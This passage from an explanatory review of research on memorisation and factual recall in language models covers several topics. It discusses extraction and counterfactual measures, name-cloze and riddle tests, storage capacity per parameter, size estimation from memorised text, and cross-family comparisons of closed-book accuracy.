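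If the reference model gives a seven-digit phone number a probability of 1 in 10 million and the tested model gives it 1 in 2, the tested model has memorised about 22 bits. Morris and colleagues contrast such cases with the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", whose 31-digit answer looks random. A reference model that could do the arithmetic would already assign that answer a high probability, so few bits would count as memorised.

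In one experiment, models were trained on random token sequences, which leave nothing to generalise, and memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels in a different set-up and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. The 3.6 figure would therefore be an unreliable basis for inferring a model's size from the texts it has memorised.

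Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large collections of real text, with duplicates removed. As the collections grew, the share of training passages that a model could complete fell until it almost equalled the share for unseen passages. They conclude that, for the largest collections, generalisation explains every successful extraction. This is consistent with the results from GPT-Neo, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately tested many passages that appeared more than once in the training text.

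The number of bits depends heavily on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the tested model's training text. If such a model has also memorised a phone number, the formula counts that phone number as general knowledge.

### Filling in a name from a novel

Two other tests lie between questions about facts and tests of exact wording. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned from, since OpenAI had not disclosed the training text. Their test, the name cloze, removes a character's name from a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains no other names. GPT-4 correctly supplied "Okonkwo" for a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* about someone going to the farm with his family to plant yams after heavy rain.

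The researchers tested 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction and told the models to guess if unsure. To check whether the names could be inferred from the passages, one of the researchers tried the task using only the information in each passage, and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the test, would score 0.6%. Although the human baseline comes from one person, the two figures suggest that lucky guesses contribute very little to the models' scores.

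GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 57% on *1984*, but far lower on most books. It averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923, 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, 3.3% on bestsellers and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. Accuracy was higher for books that appear more often on the web. For works published before 1928, the correlation between accuracy and the number of Google results for short extracts was 0.74.

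BERT is a useful check because its training text is public. The model scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers searched a copy of BERT's training collection and found the novel there, although the collection was supposed to contain only books by unpublished authors.

No such check was possible for OpenAI's models. They could have learned a passage from a study guide or a page of quotations without having seen the whole book. A model could also answer correctly without knowing the wording of the passage. If it recognised a scene from *Alice* and knew the main character's name, it could answer "Alice" every time. Chang and colleagues suggest that in another of their tests, GPT-4 might similarly identify *Pride and Prejudice* from a passage and then recall its publication date. The name cloze therefore shows that a model knows something specific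 about a book, but this may be a fact about its characters rather than its text.

### Completing riddles from memory

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones.

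To find out whether the models had memorised the originals, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked them to continue exactly. They had chosen this length in a pilot study. After 20% of the words, it was often unclear which riddle was meant. After 60%, much of what remained was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the original, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. The table gives percentages:

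| Model | Completed exactly | Completed near-verbatim | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
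| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

GPT-5.4 refused to continue four of the riddles but continued each of them on the first retry. Counting the refusals as failures would have measured the model's willingness to reproduce text along with its memory. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle near-verbatim but closely paraphrased many others, so the strict threshold understates how much it had learned.

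Models that completed more riddles near-verbatim also answered more of the originals correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.88. However, there were only nine models, and stronger models may just be better at both tasks. Comparing riddles is more informative, because when a model's continuation was closer to the original, the model was more likely to answer that riddle correctly but less likely to answer the altered version correctly. General ability should help with both versions, whereas a memorised answer helps with the original but is wrong for the altered one. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the most near-verbatim completions and still answered 86% of the altered riddles correctly, so a model can reproduce the originals without usually repeating their answers when the riddles change.

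The completion test covers only the wording of a riddle. It can show that a model has probably seen the riddle, but the model could have memorised either the wording or the answer without the other. Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3 answered about 73% of the originals correctly, though they completed at most 10% near-verbatim. They may have worked out some of the answers, but they could also have remembered solutions to riddles they could not recite.

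### Facts without sentences

Researchers who study factual knowledge make the same point in reply to the privacy researchers. They study what Nishida and colleagues call "non-verbatim memorisation". Suppose one article in the training text reports that Marta Lindqvist opened her bakery in 1962. A model could learn the year from that article and answer questions about it without being able to reproduce any of the article's sentences. An extraction test would not detect this, even though the answer depends entirely on one document and so meets the privacy researchers' own definition of memorisation.

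Evidence suggests that a model can memorise text verbatim without memorising the facts in it, and vice versa. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that different conditions may favour each kind of memorisation. A model that has learned a fact in one sentence pattern also may not be able to use it in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models retrieved newly learned facts almost perfectly when the prompt had the same form as the training statements. When the prompt was a list, a model trained only on statements scored zero. A model trained earlier on five other forms of request scored 97.7%, although both models had identical training on the facts. A tester who used only the training wording would have found no difference between the two models.

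Privacy researchers can accept all this and still defend extraction, because copyright disputes mainly concern the reproduction of exact wording. But a paraphrase that reveals a private person's address or illness can do just as much harm as the original wording.

The counterfactual approach can be adapted to facts. Zhang and colleagues also measure how much a training text x influences a different text x′, by comparing how well models trained with and without x perform on x′. The strongest influences they found were between almost identical news articles, but they expected more capable models to show influence between texts that share only their meaning. If x′ is a closed-book question, the same comparison measures how much the answer depends on x. This works better for a single fact than scoring the whole document, because predicting the year correctly in a 300-token article raises the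 share of correct tokens by only about 0.003.

### A common fact and a rare one

The table compares the measures on two questions, one about the capital of France and one about Marta Lindqvist's bakery, for a model that answers both correctly. The numbers are hypothetical, and the last three measures cover only the answer, not a whole document.

| Measure | Paris is the capital of France | Marta Lindqvist opened her bakery in 1962 |
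|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | Correct | Correct |
| Extraction | Extractable, if a one-word continuation is enough | Extractable only if the model reproduces the article's wording |
| Counterfactual influence of one document | 0: models answer correctly with or without it | 0.59: 60% correct with the article, 1% without it |
| Prior-aware ratio | 3,000: 0.9 after this prefix, 0.0003 after others | 5,000: 0.5 after this prefix, 0.0001 after others |
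| Unintended memorisation | Under 0.1 bits: 0.95 against 0.90 in the reference model | 5.6 bits: 0.5 against 0.01 in the reference model |

Closed-book accuracy does not distinguish the Paris fact from the bakery fact, and neither does the prior-aware ratio in this example. Extraction can give the opposite of the intended result, counting the Paris fact as memorised and missing the bakery fact. Counterfactual influence and the measure in bits separate the two, but each needs a comparison model that has not learned the year from the article. An outside tester can seldom be sure of having such a model when testing a proprietary model whose training text is undisclosed.

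## Does accuracy rise with model size because more facts are stored?

Larger models usually score higher on closed-book prompts. Across the 93 models of known size that Li tested, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The obvious explanation is that a larger model has room for more facts. But in the identity A = sr + (1 − s)g, accuracy also rises if a model recalls more of the facts it has stored (a higher r) or guesses better (a higher g). The three explanations make different predictions:

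| Explanation | Common facts | Rare facts | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More storage | Little gain, because small models have already stored them | Large gain | No change |
| Better recall | Gain, if small models have stored facts they cannot produce | Gain only for the few that small models have stored | No change |
| Better guessing | Gain where a name or sentence pattern narrows the options | Gain on the same kinds of question, and almost none where there are no cues | More answers that fit the cues |

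Invented subjects have no true answers, so the last column concerns answers that a cue suggests, such as "Sweden" for an invented person with a Swedish name.

Li's results for common and rare facts seem to show that larger models store more facts. A tenfold increase in model size added only 7 points on the easiest of the test's seven levels, 30 on the fourth, and 2 on the hardest. Small models apparently store most of the common facts, and even the largest store few of the rarest. However, Li used a series of increasingly large models to sort the questions. A question went into a level if that level's model answered it correctly and the next smaller model did not. Sorting this way would produce a similar pattern even if larger models stored no more facts and were only better at recalling them.

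Release dates give more independent evidence. Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, it rose by about 2 points a month. If better training methods had greatly improved recall or guessing, newer models should have beaten older ones of the same size on Li's test too. *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which re-analysed the first version of Li's test, confirmed that release date made almost no difference. Several newer models refuse to answer more often, which could still hide some improvement.

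### How much a parameter can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage directly, using generated biographies of up to 10 million fictional people. Details such as birth date, university and employer were chosen at random, so a model could not infer them. Each biography contained about 48 bits of information, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on only these biographies, then used the models' prediction errors to calculate the minimum amount of information each model must have stored.

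The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store about 3.8 million of the biographies, including the names. A model with ten times as many parameters would store roughly ten times as much information.

When a model stores ten times as many facts, its accuracy rises less than tenfold, because the added facts are rarer. Suppose a test has 100 questions about the 1,000 facts that the training text mentions most, 100 about the next 9,000 and 100 about the next 90,000. A model that has stored the top 10,000 facts gets 200 questions right, and one that has stored all 100,000 gets 300.

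The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on favourable conditions, including 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address might mark a reliable site, reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

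Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Models of about that size still fail to recall many facts from Wikipedia, so limited capacity is probably not the only cause. Those facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data, or among too much other text.

Storing a fact also does not guarantee that a model can produce it. When each person had just one fixed biography, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models trained on such text could extract almost none of the facts for other tasks. Capacity therefore limits how many facts a model can store but does not determine r.

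### A formula for size and topic

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured how recall changes with model size and topic. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to biometric voter registration. An automated service, which Smith co-founded, checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against catalogues. In a comparison with human reviewers, it never accepted a fabricated reference. The quality score, from 0 to 1, is a reference's authenticity multiplied by its relevance to the topic.

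They fitted this formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in the catalogue OpenAlex, a stand-in for how often the training text covers it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 and has an S-shaped graph, called a sigmoid. By this formula, a topic with ten times as many works improves the score about as much as doubling the model's size. For a topic with 10,000 works, it gives:

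| Parameters | Predicted quality |
|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.11 |
| 70 billion | 0.35 |
| 700 billion | 0.70 |
| 7 trillion | 0.91 |

At the bottom of the curve, models mostly fill in a template. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In the middle, each tenfold increase in model size adds a similar amount to the score. Towards the top, most references are already right and the gains shrink.

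Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variance in the 384 scores, one for each combination of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%. Smith and colleagues also report that size explains 74% to 94% of the variance within individual model families, but those figures come from fitting each model's average score across topics. The comparable figure for all 16 models is 79%, so looking within families improves the fit less than it first appears. Two of the four families also had only three models each.

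In the Llama family, accuracy rose by an average of 0.224 per tenfold increase in parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322. A model with 70 billion parameters is 8.75 times as large, so its expected gain at that rate is 0.224 × log₁₀ 8.75 = 0.21, for a score of 0.53. The two Llama models of that size scored 0.607 and 0.446. Their average is very close to 0.53, but they differ by 0.16, which is as much as would be expected from a fivefold difference in size.

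This slope is useful only over the range of model sizes where accuracy is rising. Extending the line would give an accuracy of 1.2 at 70 trillion parameters and a negative accuracy at 80 million, both impossible.

The models could also give any references they liked on a topic, so the scores reflect the ones they recall most easily. A model that has stored ten papers on malaria prevention and one that has stored a thousand could both get full marks. The ceiling may therefore come partly from asking for only ten references, and a score of 0.6 does not mean that a model has stored 60% of the literature. Rare topics, by contrast, offer few real references to choose from. OpenAlex lists only 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 on that topic, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

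The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models evidently also recall papers that are less prominent, as expected if they store more facts.

Guessing can explain little of this, because a model is very unlikely to guess a paper's exact title. When Smith and colleagues counted only exact titles of real papers, the formula fitted just as well and size mattered somewhat more.

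Better recall is harder to rule out. Smith and colleagues explain their formula by interference. In their account, a model represents more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and retrieving one also brings up noise from the others. More parameters reduce this noise. If they are right, a larger model could recall a fact that a smaller one had stored too weakly to produce.

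Mixture-of-experts models help separate the effects of storage and computation because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but lost only about a quarter of its storage capacity. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's test, total parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy and the parameters in use explained 41%.

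Smith and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which both use 17 billion parameters per token but have 109 billion and 400 billion parameters in total, respectively. Scout scored 0.209 and Maverick 0.605. This difference is hard to attribute to computation per token, although the two models may also differ in training.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Small models may store more facts than their closed-book accuracy suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the text, they tested whether the models could produce the answer and, separately, whether they could judge if a proposed answer was right.

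All eight models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. At some points, recognition was well above chance while recall was close to zero. The larger models generally learned both skills sooner, and in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini the gap between recognition and recall never fully closed.

Storage capacity cannot explain why the smaller models were slower, since billions of parameters could hold far more than 150 facts, and all the models trained on the same sentences. Size therefore seems to affect how quickly training makes a fact available for recall, which supports the recall explanation. But recognition needs less information than recall. A model with only a faint association between the medicine and the disease may accept the right pairing without having stored enough to write the name. Some of the gap between recognition and recall could therefore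 reflect partly stored facts.

The gap between recall and recognition reopened when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models. Closed-book accuracy alone would have greatly overstated how much the models had forgotten at that point.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in commercial models, using facts that vary in how widely the web covers them. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. For lottery numbers, which few pages record, recall was below recognition for every year. The gap was wider in smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, so recall scores exaggerate how much less the smaller models have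 stored.

These experiments added facts to models that had already finished their main training, so recall may develop differently when a model learns facts from scratch. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* examines facts from ordinary training and concludes from its Gemma 3 results that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. However, the share of encoded facts recalled without thinking, calculated from the paper's figures, also rose with size.

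### Inferring a model's size from famous texts

If size determined how much a model memorises, a tester could estimate a model's size from how much it has memorised. Li did this with factual questions. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Moby Dick* and the Bible, because nearly every developer's training text should contain them.

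The test gives a model between 4 and 24 words from a text and asks for the next one. Nikolić sampled 100 places in each text for each of six lengths, and counted a place as correct if the model got it right with any of five prompts. To allow for general skill at predicting text, he also subtracted the model's accuracy on four obscure recent works. The accuracies with and without this subtraction give 444 numbers per model. A statistical method, principal component analysis, condenses them into a single score z that captures the largest differences between models. Nikolić then fitted

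size in billions = 41.18e^(0.62z)

A score of 0 corresponds to 41 billion parameters, and each additional point multiplies the estimate by about 1.9.

The method worked well for dense models. Nikolić left out each of 19 models in turn, refitted the formula to the others and used it to estimate the omitted model's size. Every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. This is strong evidence that memorisation of text rises with model size, but it does not show whether larger models store more of the text or recall it better.

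For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić reported only lower bounds. He set each bound at half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly outperformed, whichever was higher. All 16 bounds were below the true sizes, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of them. The unadjusted estimates were 37 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout and 118 billion for Maverick. Both are far too low, but their ratio is close to the true one, which again suggests that total parameters matter even when a model uses few at a time.

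Architecture cannot explain all the errors. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro are mixture-of-experts models with about a trillion parameters each, yet the formula estimated 667 billion for the first and 198 billion for the second. Differences in training text, training length or later tuning could all contribute. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, the formula estimated 302 billion parameters, although the model has only 176 billion. Nikolić had argued that a mixture-of-experts model should never appear larger than its total size, and this model stayed within that limit only because he halved the estimate.

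The error in size estimates for closed models is unknown, because their developers have not published the sizes. Nikolić's lower bounds range from 2 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 nano to 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. His unadjusted estimates are 866 billion for Opus 4.6 and 122 billion for GPT-4.1. Li's method puts them in the opposite order, at 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6 with thinking and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1, though their ranges overlap. The two methods differ by a factor of 18 for GPT-4.1, so at least one must be strongly affected by something other than size. Nikolić's test requires a model to output exactly one word and to continue a famous text without refusing, while Li's penalises models that decline to answer.

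Scoring rules can matter as much. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that negative scores on any level had been rounded up to zero in the released results, which mainly helped small models, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li then dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed faulty questions, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Larger models scored higher in every version, but the relationship was too loose to determine a particular model's size.

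### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies measures s, r and g together as size changes. A researcher could do so by training models of several sizes on the same text, with biographies of invented people mixed in. Some of these people would appear once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. A second group of invented people would have similar names but appear nowhere in the training text.

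Questions about the second group would show how often models of each size guess correctly. For the first group, asking a model to complete the training sentences would show which facts it had stored, and ordinary questions would show how many of those it could recall. The training sentences should state each fact in several ways, so that the model learns the fact and not just one wording of it.

The researcher could also add storage without adding computation. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) suggests that architectures that allow this would be especially useful for studying how capacity grows. If such a model gained as much accuracy as an ordinary model of the same total size, the extra storage would be enough to explain the gain.

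In a hypothetical example, a small model has s = 0.30, r = 0.60 and g = 0.05, and a large one has s = 0.50, r = 0.80 and g = 0.10. Their accuracies are 21.5% and 45%. Raising only the small model's storage to the large model's level would add 11 points, raising only its recall rate would add 6, and raising only its guess rate would add 3.5. Together these account for 20.5 points of the 23.5-point gap. The other 3 come from interactions between the changes, mainly because the large model also recalls its additional facts at the higher rate.

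## Can memorisation rates be compared across model families?

Models of the same size from different families can differ widely in closed-book accuracy. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from the French developer Mistral, tested several base models under identical settings. On TriviaQA, Google's Gemma 3 4B answered 64.0% of the questions correctly and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B answered 53.0%. We can conclude from this that the Gemma model has memorised more quiz facts only if the recall rate r and the guess rate g are about the same in both models.

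### The world-capitals experiment

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested what models do when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 such prompts. They gave these to GPT-2 and to Pythia, a series of research models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and checked whether each answer named the country's real capital or the one stated in the prompt.

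Models gave the true capital more often when the Pile mentioned the country frequently, and they adopted the false capital less often when it was a well-known city. Larger models also gave the true capital more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But Yu and colleagues assumed that the models knew the capitals, without reporting a closed-book baseline that could confirm it.

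They also showed how easily this rate can change. When they altered the output of one of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B, the components that carry information from one word to another, the share of answers that gave the true capital fell from 43% to 4%. The change may have blocked recall or made the model favour the prompt over what it had memorised, but it is unlikely to have erased that many capitals from the model's memory.

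Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral 3. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and added five relations:

- the sports of 532 athletes
- the authors of 500 books
- the headquarters of 500 companies
- the founders of 203 companies
- 193 official languages

Each model generated at most ten tokens, and an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted name. All models received the same plain text, with no chat format even for the instruction-tuned ones.

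The closed-book baseline used 2,146 unfinished sentences, one for each fact. Accuracy rose with model size, from 13% for Pythia 160M to 53% for Pythia 12B, and from 28% for the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) to 64% for the largest (14 billion). The Ministral 3 base models reached 78%.

These overall figures depend on the mix of questions. A quarter of the sentences require the model to name an athlete's sport, and there are only 33 different answers for the 532 athletes, so a model could often guess correctly.

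### How the baseline changes the results under conflict

When the prompt contradicted the true answer, the GPT-2 models never gave that answer for book authors, company headquarters or company founders. For authors, this doesn't show that the models relied on the prompt, because they named none of the authors in the baseline either.

For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters scored 85% or more on the baseline. When the prompt contained a conflicting false statement, Pythia 1.4B gave the true capital for only about 39% of prompts, close to the 43% Yu and colleagues had found. The false statement evidently changed many answers the model could otherwise have got right.

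Suppose two models each give the true answer to 10% of prompts that contain a conflicting false statement. Without the false statements, the first model answers 12% correctly and the second 80%. Adding the false statements therefore makes the first model lose a sixth of its correct answers and the second seven-eighths, although their memorised-answer rates are the same.

Model families can also rank differently under conflict than they do at baseline. The table gives percentages for the largest base model in each of three families. The last column is the average of Fouilhé and colleagues' results for countries of different prominence.

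| Model | Right without conflict, all six relations | Gave the false answer under conflict, all six relations | Gave the true capital under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 53 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | 64 | 40 | 28 |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 78 | 73 | 67 |

Ministral 3 has the highest closed-book accuracy, but across the six relations it gave the false answer almost twice as often as Qwen3. On capitals alone, it kept to the true answer more than twice as often as Qwen3. Size can also mislead within a family. Pythia 12B did better than Pythia 2.8B on the baseline, but under conflict it gave the true capital for only 44% of prompts, compared with 64% for the smaller model.

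### Wording and scoring

Fouilhé and colleagues also varied the wording of the question that followed the false statement about a capital. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B never gave the true capital in the question-and-answer format, but it did so 71% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time when that sentence began with "Of course". This 95-percentage-point swing was the largest they found. The swings were 7 to 16 points for GPT-2 and 90 points for Pythia 12B.

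All of those prompts contained a false statement, so the 95 points measure how wording affects whether a model follows the prompt or gives the memorised answer. Fouilhé and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the baseline. "Of course" may simply signal that common knowledge should follow. For closed-book questions without a conflict, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that rewording had no significant effect on overall scores.

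However, the difference in wording complicates comparisons between the two tests. The baseline used unfinished sentences and the main conflict test used questions and answers, so a drop from one to the other reflects both the false statement and the change in format.

The baseline depends on the scoring rule. Under the two-candidate rule, even the models that named no authors scored at least 50%, the average score for random guessing.

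Asking models to choose between candidate answers makes differences between families look smaller. Suppose one model has stored 20% of the authors and another 60%, and both can recall everything they have stored. If neither can guess a name, they will score 20% and 60% when they have to write the answer. With two candidates, each will also get about half of the remaining questions right by guessing, so they will score about 60% and 80%.

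A ten-token limit may also affect model families differently. Each family has its own tokeniser, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for Pythia and GPT-2, 131,000 for Ministral 3 and 152,000 for Qwen3. A larger vocabulary usually splits a name into fewer tokens, so a longer answer fits within the limit. Instruction-tuned models that begin with a polite preamble may reach the limit before they answer.

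### A test designed for comparing families

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tried to remove the effect of wording by prompting models with a list of pairs that share a relation instead of a question. Given "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", for example, the model has to infer that Einstein's birth year comes next, though the actual prompts contain 50 solved pairs. They then calculate the probability of each of 100 possible answers by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so that they can compare names of any length in any family's vocabulary. A random choice would be right 1% of the time.

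The researchers first compared the method with ordinary prompts on four models and 12 relations, letting the models write their answers. On average, the models got 61% right with the lists of pairs, 45% with hand-written sentences and 32% with sentences mined from text. The format of a prompt can matter a great deal even without a conflict. The 50 examples probably account for much of the gain, because putting words back between the pairs made little difference in the one relation where the researchers tried it.

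They then tested 49 open models on 20,000 Wikidata facts in 50 relations. Near 7 billion parameters, the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families did better than Pythia, Bloom and OPT, an older family from Meta. Gemma 7B scored 75.0% and Llama 2 7B 74.1%, but Bloom 7.1B scored only 54.8%. The difference between families outweighed a fifteenfold difference in size, as Gemma 2B (66.6%) scored higher than both Pythia 12B (64.8%) and OPT 30B (58.8%).

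The method gives every model the same prompt, but some models may use it better than others. Models with lower accuracy needed more examples before their scores levelled off, so some of the gap could reflect difficulty in inferring the relation. Models can also guess. Pythia 70M scored 33%, far above the 1% expected from a random choice, but some of its right answers may have come from cues in names or from choosing common answers.

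Equal scores also need not mean that two models have memorised the same facts. Wu and colleagues report that the largest model in a family often misses facts that the smallest gets right. For Pythia, they report that the largest model gets only 40% of the smallest model's facts right. This is hard to believe, because the largest model got 65% of all the facts right, so it would have to do worse on the facts the smallest model knew than on the rest. The same problem appears in all six families they list. The percentages would make more sense as the share of the largest model's facts that the smallest also gets right.

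### Does the amount of training text explain the ranking?

Pythia's developers trained it on 300 billion tokens. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion for Qwen3, 120 times as many. This may help explain why Qwen3 did better than Pythia on the baseline. But the number of tokens alone does not determine the ranking, because Qwen3 did not beat Ministral 3, for which Mistral reports only 1 to 3 trillion.

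The tests in *Ministral 3* allow a wider comparison of base models. The token counts for Gemma come from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Reported training tokens | TriviaQA (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 1–3 trillion | 74.9 | 67.6 |
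| Qwen3 14B | 36 trillion | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1–3 trillion | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 1–3 trillion | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Ministral's small training-token total is misleading. Mistral started from a 24B model, removed parts of it to make the 14B model, and trained the result to match the original's predictions. It then made the 8B model from the 14B one, and the 3B from the 8B. The Ministral models could therefore have learned facts from text outside their own 1 to 3 trillion training tokens. The 14B model kept most of the original's accuracy on TriviaQA, which was 79.3%.

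Gemma 3 4B is a better counterexample, because it matched Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA with half the parameters and a ninth of the reported training tokens. Its much lower score on MATH suggests that the two families' training data differ in content as well as amount. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and includes trillions of tokens of machine-written textbooks, questions and code. Its developers also increased the proportion of science, code and reasoning text in a later training stage of about 5 trillion tokens. Such text may add little to the knowledge that TriviaQA tests, such as who wrote a particular novel.

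The date of the training text also affects the comparison. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, so it cannot have learned who won the 2022 football World Cup. Most capitals and all book authors stay the same, but companies sometimes move their headquarters, and a newer model may then give a correct answer that Pythia could not have learned.

Even "equal size" can be ambiguous. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Fouilhé and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only dense models. On Li's test, total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

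Li's results also show how far families can depart from a common trend. Llama 3.1 70B scored as high as a typical model about four times its size, while several small Qwen models scored only as high as typical models 30% to 40% of their size. But Li used four Qwen models to help sort the questions into levels, which could have biased the scores of related Qwen models in either direction.

### Models trained largely on synthetic text

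Microsoft's Phi models provide the clearest evidence that the kind of training text matters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained mainly on synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. Synthetic exercises, discussions and similar material made up 40% of the training tokens, rewritten web pages made up 15%, and ordinary web pages made up another 15%. The rest came from code, books and academic sources.

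Phi-4 scored 56.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 42.9% for Qwen 2.5 14B. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0%, below both the Qwen model (5.4%) and its predecessor, Phi-3 (7.6%). Some of the drop from Phi-3 may come from Phi-4 declining to answer, since Microsoft's later tuning included examples intended to reduce made-up answers. Before tuning, Phi-4 scored only 0.7 to 1.5 points below Phi-3 on TriviaQA.

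Experiments with base models avoid that complication. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 14.8 points lower than Phi-3 on TriviaQA, although it did better at mathematics and coding. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the gap shrank to 7.7 points.

Abdin and colleagues also compared mixtures of training text, keeping model size the same and training on 1 trillion tokens each time. The model trained on synthetic text and ordinary web pages scored 10.6 points higher on TriviaQA than the one trained on synthetic text and rewritten pages. The choice of text alone produced a gap almost as large as the 11 points between Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B.

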